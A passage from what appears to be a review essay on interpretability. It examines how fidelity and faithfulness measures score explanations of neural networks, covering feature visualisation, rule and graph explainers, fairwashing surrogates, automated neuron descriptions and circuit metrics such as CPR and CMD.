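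Görgün and colleagues report that their images are easier to understand than those of older methods, including in a study with human participants. But when a method starts from photographs of candles, a recognisable candle in the result is weak evidence of what the network uses to identify candles. It is more useful to know whether the image helps people predict the network's response to a new photograph.

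Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the choice between natural and high-scoring images as a matter of degree. They sample images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common an image is in nature, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. At $\beta = 0$, the samples are ordinary images. As $\beta$ grows, high scores matter more. Suppose one image has an activation of 2, and another has an activation of 5 but is 1,000 times rarer. At $\beta = 1$, the first is still about 50 times more likely to appear. At $\beta = 3$, the second is about 8 times more likely.

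This avoids showing only photographs above some activation threshold, where a small change in the threshold can change which examples appear. Zhou and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its images strongly activate the unit, which is different from fidelity. Their formula balances activation against naturalness but doesn't measure how well the images help a person predict the network.

### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

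Defenders of synthetic images can reply that nobody should treat one as a complete description. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and they saw it as one tool to combine with others. On this view, a researcher uses a picture to guess what a unit responds to, then tests the guess. Diverse examples and low-scoring images help correct a first impression.

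The human experiments partly support this advice. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, showing people nine high-scoring and nine low-scoring images instead of one high-scoring image raised their accuracy from 64% to 72% with synthetic images and from 73% to 91% with photographs. The extra examples therefore widened the gap between the two. In the covering task, neither nine diverse synthetic images nor a mixture of synthetic images and photographs did better than photographs alone.

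Geirhos and colleagues largely agree with the modest version of the defence. They recommend using synthetic images, always alongside real examples, to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. This advice is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that optimisation reliably isolates causes.

How accurately people predict responses to photographs is also a poor measure of how well a picture helps them form hypotheses. A picture that suggests three wrong ideas and one right one may still be useful if the ideas are easy to test. Participants in the prediction experiments couldn't form a hypothesis and then check it. The survey with planted triggers came closer to this use, and constructed images did help people identify some of the triggers.

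## Does high fidelity show that an explanation is right?

The best argument for fidelity is that anyone can check it by counting how often a rule matches the network. But a rule that describes nothing can have high fidelity, and even a rule that predicts nearly all of the network's answers may rely on different features from those the network uses.

### A rule that never applies

An empty rule, which matches nothing, has a fidelity of 0.98 when the network assigns only 2% of inputs to the class. Here it is next to two rules that do find members of the class, for a network that assigns 20 of 1,000 inputs to it:

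| Rule | Matches in the class | Matches outside it | Fidelity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Narrow | 10 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Broad | 20 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Fidelity ranks the empty rule above the broad one, even though the broad rule matches every input in the class. The last two columns show common fixes for this problem. Balanced accuracy averages the share of the class that the rule matches and the share of other inputs that it leaves out. F1 combines precision $P$ and coverage $C$ as $2PC/(P+C)$.

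Balanced accuracy and F1 both rank the empty rule last, but they rank the other two differently. The broad rule scores higher on balanced accuracy, although 30 of its 50 matches are wrong, because those 30 are only 3% of the inputs outside the class. The narrow rule scores higher on F1, although it misses half the class. F1 also has its own base-rate problem when the class is common. If the network puts 80% of inputs in the class, a rule that matches every input has an F1 of 0.89.

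Per-class fidelity reports the two shares separately, as 0% and 100% for the empty rule and 100% and 97% for the broad one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as an option for imbalanced data. I think it is the best of the three repairs if researchers also report the size of the class, because readers can then calculate all the other measures.

None of these measures reflects how close a decision was. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.51 and a surrogate gives it 0.49, they count as disagreeing completely. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) criticises F1 for this and compares the probabilities instead. That works for surrogates that produce probabilities, but a logical rule only gives a yes or no.

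### Scoring what the reader sees

GLGExplainer and GraphTrail fit their formulas to internal concepts, then draw a subgraph for each concept so that people can read the formula. In *LogicXGNN*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Geng, Zhao and colleagues object that both methods measure fidelity on the concepts, which users never see. If a concept covers several kinds of ring and the drawing shows only one, a reader who applies the formula to the drawing will get different answers from those used to calculate the fidelity score.

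Geng and colleagues therefore propose data-grounded fidelity, written Fid_D. A program checks whether each test graph contains the subgraphs shown to the user, and works out which class's rule the graph satisfies. If it satisfies no rule, or the rules of several classes, the answer counts as wrong. The score is

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\, \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_{rule}(G) = y(G)\big]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

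where $y(G)$ is the network's answer, $\hat y_{rule}(G)$ is the rule's answer, and the weights $w$ make up for differences in class size. If the weights make every class count equally, Fid_D is balanced accuracy with unclear answers counted as errors.

The same explanations look much worse under this measure. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, on concepts | GLGExplainer, Fid_D | GraphTrail, on concepts | GraphTrail, Fid_D | LogicXGNN, Fid_D |
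|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB (networks of actors) | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

GraphTrail's fall on BBBP from 97.2 to 50.0 is an example of the empty rule. All the subgraphs it drew for this dataset were chemically impossible, so no molecule contained them and the rule never applied. This failure is hard to see in F1 weighted by class size. GraphTrail's weighted F1 on BBBP is 67%, the same as a rule would get by putting every molecule in the class that holds about 77% of them.

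The low scores are partly due to a programming error. GraphTrail's code combines two versions of each subgraph on the assumption that both list the nodes in the same order, which a comment in the code marks as incorrect. GraphTrail's developers told Geng and colleagues that the error doesn't affect fidelity, which they measure before drawing anything. The formula's fidelity is indeed unaffected, but that doesn't help a reader who has only the drawings. Still, the low scores reflect GraphTrail's current code more than its approach.

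GLGExplainer's scores near zero have a different cause, probably graphs that satisfy both classes' rules or neither. On Mutagenicity, a subgraph in one class's rule is part of a larger subgraph in the other's, so any molecule with the larger subgraph contains both.

These scores may understate how well GLGExplainer performs. Geng and colleagues had to generate the local explanations themselves, because the published code doesn't include that step. They describe their results as largely consistent with the original ones, but their fidelity on BAMultiShapes was 0.575, while Azzolin and colleagues reported 0.96.

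### How LogicXGNN builds its rules

LogicXGNN starts from concrete pieces of the training graphs:

1. It gives each node a code for the shape of its surroundings, out to as many steps as the network has layers.
2. A decision tree finds the few numbers in the network's embeddings, with a threshold for each, that best reproduce the network's answers. LogicXGNN records which thresholds each node exceeds. The shape code and this record together form a predicate, and a graph satisfies a predicate if at least one of its nodes does.
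3. A second tree predicts the class from the predicates a graph satisfies. Every path through the tree ends in one class, so the rules can't conflict.
4. Further trees translate the predicates into conditions on the input, such as "at least two of these bonds join carbon to oxygen".

Its Fid_D averages 79% over the five datasets, against 58% for GraphTrail, but the comparison favours it in two ways. A graph can satisfy one of the method's predicates through the translated conditions, while the other methods need an exact copy of a subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report its best result over several tree depths. On Twitch, a much larger dataset of users' social networks, its Fid_D is only 60%.

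Fid_D fixes a fault by giving credit only for what the explanation shows. But a computer still applies the rules, and the score still measures only whether the answers match.

### Why EDGE's two measures disagree

A rule can also be closer to the truth than to the network, as EvoLearner's rule for MUTAG was. Besides the two logical methods described earlier, Sapkota and colleagues tested PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which mark an important subgraph for each node separately. On MUTAG, the two measures rank the two kinds of explanation in opposite orders:

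| Method | Explanation | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | Subgraphs | 0.756 | 0.603 |
| SubgraphX | Subgraphs | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| EvoLearner | Logical rule | 0.694 | 0.718 |
| CELOE | Logical rule | 0.682 | 0.682 |

As with TREPAN, comparing the two columns shows how many of the network's mistakes an explanation repeats. With two classes, if the network is wrong on a share $m$ of inputs and the explanation repeats a share $r$ of those mistakes, then

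$$\text{agreement with network} - \text{agreement with true labels} = m(2r - 1)$$

The network's validation accuracy on MUTAG was 0.72, so its error rate $m$ is about 0.28. With that value, PGExplainer repeats roughly 77% of the network's mistakes and EvoLearner roughly 46%. On the other two datasets, the network was right at least 93% of the time, so the measures could not differ much. The subgraph methods led on both datasets.

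Fidelity is the right measure for explaining the network, but the comparison favoured the subgraph methods. A logical method has to cover every node with one rule per class, while the subgraph methods produce a new explanation for each node. If the subgraph predictions came from running the network on the subgraphs, as is usual, they would also easily reproduce the network's own mistakes.

These results also depend on the choice of repair. On BGS, EvoLearner has a slightly higher F1 than PGExplainer (0.586 against 0.566), although its fidelity is far lower (0.538 against 0.703). EvoLearner's rule matches most nodes, which keeps its coverage high. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is higher for PGExplainer (about 0.67 against 0.63).

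### The same answers for different reasons

Even with better scoring, two models can agree on every answer while using different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A rule that uses race could then predict the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

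Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which means producing the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which means matching the model's internal steps. Fidelity measures only behavioural faithfulness.

When features are correlated, a wrong explanation can have high fidelity. Suppose a network detects only feature A, and a rule tests only for feature B. They disagree on exactly the inputs that have one feature without the other. If 30 of 1,000 inputs are like this, the rule's fidelity is 0.97, even though the network does not use B at all.

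The wrong rule can even have higher fidelity than the right one. For example, a rule about A may be slightly inaccurate because it requires an exact subgraph and misses 40 variants that the network accepts. Its fidelity is then 0.96, and a search for the highest fidelity will select the rule about B.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even perfect fidelity doesn't show that an explanation is right. In their example, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. The model answers "yes" when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation answers "yes" when $x_1 \geq 0$, so they agree on all the data but use different features. Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal the difference, because the two features will be equal there too.

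### High-fidelity explanations that mislead people

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail and asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender.

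The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It was a set of readable rules, not a neural network, so they could also show people the model itself. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
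|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

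A strict search for the highest fidelity would have picked the second explanation, which reveals the use of race and gender. But its fidelity is only 0.7 percentage points higher, so a small preference for shorter rules could reverse the choice.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the features people want and omits those they object to. An acceptable explanation with enough fidelity to satisfy the user exists whenever

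$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \leq \epsilon_+$$

Here $L$ is how often the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model, and $\epsilon_R$ is how often the best acceptable model does. $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by requiring an acceptable explanation of the best acceptable model, and $\epsilon_+$ is the most disagreement the user will tolerate. If $L$, $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are 1%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the left side is 4.5%, so a user who accepts 95% fidelity can be misled. $\epsilon_R$ is small when the remaining features together reveal race or gender, as a postcode might.

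A company could exploit this. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built a program that searches for rule lists that closely match an unfair model but look much fairer. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much fidelity a surrogate loses when it is made to look fairer. On four datasets, they found surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness and fidelities above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90%. The surrogates matched the model about as well on people they hadn't been fitted to.

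A surrogate can hide much of a model's disparity between groups while changing few of its decisions. Suppose a model approves 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 25 more women but otherwise copies every decision halves the gap to 5 points, and its fidelity is 97.5%.

### Changing the inputs

Defenders of fidelity can reply that these examples used the wrong test. If two features always go together in the data, researchers can create inputs in which they don't. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, lowering $x_2$ from 0.2 to −0.3 while keeping the other feature at 0.2 changes the model's answer but not the explanation's.

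Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, build this test into the search. Their method chooses the explanation $E$ that solves

$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $B$ is the model, $\ell$ measures their disagreement, and $\Delta$ is a set of small changes that affect only a few features. The explanation therefore has to match the model even after the change that makes it look worst. For models with numerical outputs, they prove that if this error averages at most $\epsilon$, then changing a single feature by a permitted amount affects the model and the explanation almost equally. The two effects differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. Ordinary fidelity guarantees nothing of the kind.

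They report that this does not lower fidelity on the original data compared with existing methods. However, the guarantee covers only the changes in $\Delta$, which somebody has to choose. The choice is harder for graphs, because changing one bond can make a molecule out-of-distribution.

A more direct test, as in masking fidelity, is to change the feature named in the explanation and see whether the network's answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies this idea to language models by checking whether the concepts that most affect a model's answers are the ones mentioned in its explanations.

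The intervention has to fit the rule. Suppose the rule is "contains a red node" and a graph has two red nodes. Removing one doesn't change the prediction, because the other still satisfies the rule, so a test that removes only one would reject a correct explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that on some tasks, a minimal subgraph that identifies the class can score zero on this kind of test, because it leaves out other possible causes. A fair test of the global rule would remove every red node.

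### Simpler rules and published disagreements

Limiting an explanation's complexity can also help, because a complicated surrogate has more ways to reconstruct a missing feature from the others. But a simple rule can still be wrong. The rule about $x_1$ is as short as the rule about $x_2$, and the misleading bail explanations were short enough to read in full.

Rudin would avoid the problem by replacing the opaque model with a readable one. She points to a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Her argument is strong when such a model exists, and she believes one often does for data with meaningful features. Replacing the model doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how an existing network works.

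Researchers can also publish the cases in which the explanation and the network disagree. In the fairwashing calculation, fidelity is 97.5%, but all 25 disagreements involve women whom the model rejected and the surrogate approved, a pattern that anyone who saw the list would notice. Even without bad intentions, fidelity can be lower for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that such gaps persisted even when the training data contained the groups in equal numbers, which is a good reason to report fidelity for each group.

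Showing several explanations with similar fidelity also helps. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If some look fair and others don't, a fair-looking one is weak evidence that the model is fair. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly let six more students request different explanations of the bail model, such as one organised by race and gender, and only one of the six trusted the model.

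When two features always occur together, there are no disagreements to publish. Showing several explanations would reveal that the data can't be used to choose between them, but finding out which feature the network uses requires testing it on changed inputs.

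## The same choice in explaining parts of language models

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Researchers rarely try to explain the whole model. Some describe one component at a time, and others look for the group of components that carries out one task. In both cases they must choose between explanations that are associated with high scores and explanations that match what the model does.

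The components are usually neurons or features. A neuron's activation is a single number that depends on the text. A feature is a combination of neurons, often found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active features at a time. A description such as "names of years" is a global explanation of one component because it should hold for all texts. This is closely parallel to explaining a class, with the activation in place of the class score.

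### The strongest texts change with the dataset

Many descriptions of a language model's components start from the texts that activate each component most. This is output maximisation restricted to real inputs instead of constructed ones. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried it on BERT, an early language model, with four collections of sentences.

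Neuron 221 shows the problem. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection on its own would have given a clear description, but a different one.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 4 of the 29 random sets. But they also found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets that scored highest on a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons). A clear pattern among the top texts is therefore weak evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

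Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest ten differ from one collection to the next. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

### Scoring a description by predicting activations

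Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the scoring. GPT-4 first writes a short description of a neuron from examples of its activations. Then GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on a set of texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

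Here $a_i$ is the actual activation, $c_i$ is the predicted activation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. In principle this is a form of fidelity, because it measures how well the description predicts the component's behaviour on data.

OpenAI researchers released descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. In its summary, OpenAI claims only that these high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". That qualification matters because each score came from ten texts, five with the highest activations and five picked at random, according to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

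Such a sample can hide a description that is too broad. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five texts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. A random text exposes the mistake only if it contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. The description will nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half the strings it covers.

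The sample can also leave out texts that the description misses. Suppose another neuron activates on 1,000 of 100,000 texts. The strongest 200 activations are on texts containing "2000", and the other 800 are on texts about prices. The description "the year 2000" fits the top five texts perfectly but covers only 20% of the texts that activate the neuron. The five random texts have about a 4% chance of including any of the other 800.

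*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on a network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs, not concentrated where its activation is highest. This suggests that weak activations matter too.

### Checking the highest-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They had another language model write sentences that fit each description, and checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also collected sentences that activated the neuron, and checked whether the description fit them.

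Precision was 0.64 and coverage was 0.50, for an average F1 of 0.56. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The test was strict in counting any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI had claimed to explain only the top of the range. That may explain some of the missed cases, but not the low precision, because the neuron didn't activate at all on 36% of the sentences that fitted the description. F1 also had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but this is weak evidence about the score's value in general, because all 300 neurons had scores in the top 0.6%.

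They also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. In a prompt about the year after a given year, they replaced a neuron's value with its value for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect.

Cost is one reason to sample few texts. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. But choosing better texts need not be expensive. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes feature descriptions, lists an EleutherAI scoring method that uses activating texts from different parts of the activation range instead of only the top.

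### Which scores notice a bad description?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare 18 ways of scoring a description of a neuron. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on pets. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

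| Description | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a part of the model that responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on coverage, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. People who judge only whether a description fits the top-activating inputs are measuring its coverage of those inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most existing evaluations with human judges work this way.

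Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. For each neuron, they started with a known correct description and a list of the inputs it fits. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, to imitate one that is too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons in image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a description perfectly.

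The last column below comes from a separate experiment that scored every pairing of a neuron with a description. A value of 1 would mean that every correct pairing scored higher than every wrong one, and random guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Real neurons where it fell, missing labels | Real neurons where it fell, extra labels | Picking out correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
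| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Coverage | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Cosine similarity, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed both tests.

Accuracy is the same measure as plain fidelity, with "the neuron is highly active" in place of "the network predicts the class". It fails both tests for the same reason that an empty rule can have high fidelity. Suppose a neuron activates on 50 of 100,000 inputs. Accuracy falls by 0.00025 if the description misses half of these inputs, and by 0.0005 if it includes 50 wrong ones. Either error lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75 when half the inputs are missing, but only to 0.99975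 when the description is too broad. With a perfectly clean neuron, the right description would still have the highest accuracy, but by a margin that any noise could reverse.

The mean activation difference is the measure most similar to the output score. It is the average activation on inputs that fit the description, minus the average on the rest. If the neuron's activation is 10 on its 50 inputs and 0 elsewhere, the correct description gets 10, and a description that covers only half of them gets 9.998. As with class scores, making the description too narrow barely lowers the score.

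The two rows for correlation show how much the choice of texts matters. Both use the same formula, but for the last row Oikarinen and colleagues took half the sample from the top 0.2% of activations, much as Bills and colleagues had done. Correlation then went from the best score in the table at picking out correct descriptions to the worst. These results come from components with known functions, such as the final neurons of a classifier. The researchers present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes could still fail in other ways.

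### Describing a feature by its effect

A description of what activates a feature may not explain how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on text about competition in business and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the activating text and the effect on output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

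They compared the usual method, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, with two methods that start from its effect on the model's output. One uses a single matrix multiplication to calculate which tokens the feature directly promotes. The other sets the feature to a high value, runs the model on 32 short random prompts, and finds the tokens whose scores change most. In all three methods, a language model turns the texts or tokens into a description.

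The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model was writing, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

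Descriptions based on the top texts did better on the input test, while those from the two effect-based methods usually did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three methods beat each of them on both tests, except that a more elaborate method based on activating texts, which generates several descriptions and keeps the best, did slightly better on the input test. When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, the two descriptions were similar in 41 pairs and had no clear relation in 13. In another 23, the effect-based description was a more general version of the other, and in the remaining 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together.

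The effect-based methods could also find inputs that a dataset lacked. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features never activated on the available texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features and wrote prompts from the tokens those features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, which carries information between layers, and 9.1% of those from inside the layers.

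"Output" has a different meaning here. Maximising a feature's activation means searching for inputs that the feature responds to, while the output test measures how the feature changes the text the model writes. The output test is closer to masking fidelity, since both change something and measure the effect. It is still related to maximisation, because the researchers raise the feature to high values, which may produce effects that its ordinary activations don't have. The input test has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues found in evaluations with generated inputs, which is that a description can pass even if it is too narrow. For example, "the year 2000" passes easily for a feature that responds to every year.

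### Circuits that beat the whole model

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. A standard task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers run the model on this prompt but replace the values of everything outside the circuit, usually with those from an altered prompt. They then compute the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

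Some components work against the right answer. In an invented model, component A adds 4 to the logit difference, B adds 1, and C subtracts 2, so the full model has a logit difference of 3:

| Circuit | Logit difference | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 higher |
| A and B | 5 | 2 higher |
| A and C | 2 | 1 lower |
| A, B and C | 3 | Equal |

A search for the highest logit difference leaves out C and finds a circuit that does the task better than the model, while a search for the closest match to the model has to keep C. If C is the reason the model sometimes gets the name wrong, the circuit with the higher logit difference omits the cause of those errors.

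Masking fidelity has the same ambiguity. A lower Fid− is better, so a part of the graph that gets a higher probability than the whole graph scores better than a part that gets exactly the same probability.

### CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, found that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for both aims, and sometimes mixed them by searching for one and scoring the other. They start from a single ratio,

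$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model, and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every component has been replaced. The ratio is 1 if the circuit matches the model. In the example it is 1.67 for A and B together, and 0.67 for A and C. Two measures then summarise it over circuits of every size:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk$$

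Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the connections. In practice Mueller and colleagues use ten values of $k$, from 0.1% to 100%. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards a high logit difference. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of all sizes match the model, and it penalises a circuit as much for doing better than the model as for doing worse.

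CMD and CPR give different information only when some circuit does better than the model. Otherwise $\lvert 1-f \rvert$ equals $1-f$, so CMD is 1 minus CPR for the same circuits. For example, random circuits for the name task in GPT-2 have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75.

Most methods first estimate how much each connection contributes. Edge attribution patching approximates the contribution of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

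$$(a_u - a'_u)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

which is the change in $u$'s activation between the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply the logit difference responds to $v$'s input. A negative result means that the connection works against the right answer. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the connections with the highest values. For CMD, they keep those with the largest values regardless of sign. With room for two components in the example, they would choose A and B for CPR, and A and C for CMD. One set of estimates thus produces two circuits, and the choice of objective comes down to whether the minus sign counts.

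### Does the ranking of methods change?

The table shows two of the benchmark's model-task combinations. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. The versions with averaged slopes compute the slope at several points between the two prompts, starting from either the model's inputs or its internal activations. Neuron attribution rates single neurons instead of connections.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2, names | CMD, GPT-2, names | CPR, Llama-3.1, multiple choice | CMD, Llama-3.1, multiple choice |
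|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing each connection in turn | 2.30 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Edge attribution | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Edge attribution, averaged slopes (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Edge attribution, averaged slopes (activations) | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Neuron attribution, averaged slopes | 0.76 | 0.27 | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 | – | – |
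| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, neuron attribution with averaged slopes had the best CPR of the seven methods tested but the second-worst CMD. Both results were nearly the same on a private test set.

On the name task, five methods have almost the same CMD, but their CPR ranges from 0.97 to 2.30. Uniform gradient sampling has the lowest CPR of the five. It learns which connections to keep by training the circuit to reproduce the model's predictions, so success means a ratio close to 1, which gives a lower CPR than overshooting does. For multiple choice with the model Qwen-2.5, however, the same method had the highest CPR of all (1.17) and only a middling CMD (0.20).

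The choice of measure matters less for the overall winner, since edge attribution with slopes averaged from the inputs generally did best on both measures. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the benchmark, a combination of several methods had both the highest CPR and the lowest CMD on the leaderboard. One set of estimates can evidently serve both aims, but these results don't show that one circuit can, because the benchmark allows a different circuit for each measure.

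Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid. They suggest CPR for finding the components that support a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable. I think CMD is the better default for understanding how a model works, because a circuit that outperforms the model describes a different model.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding harmful components. Suppose one component subtracts 2 and five others add 1 each, so the model's total is again 3. A method that first keeps the component with the largest magnitude will choose the harmful one, and that circuit has a ratio of −0.67, which is further from 1 than the empty circuit's ratio of 0. CMD does penalise such methods on small circuits, but the fault lies in choosing components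 by magnitude alone, since a search for the closest match would have started with a helpful one. Researchers still use CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reported only CMD when it tested a new attribution method on the benchmark.

### Matching one number or the whole prediction

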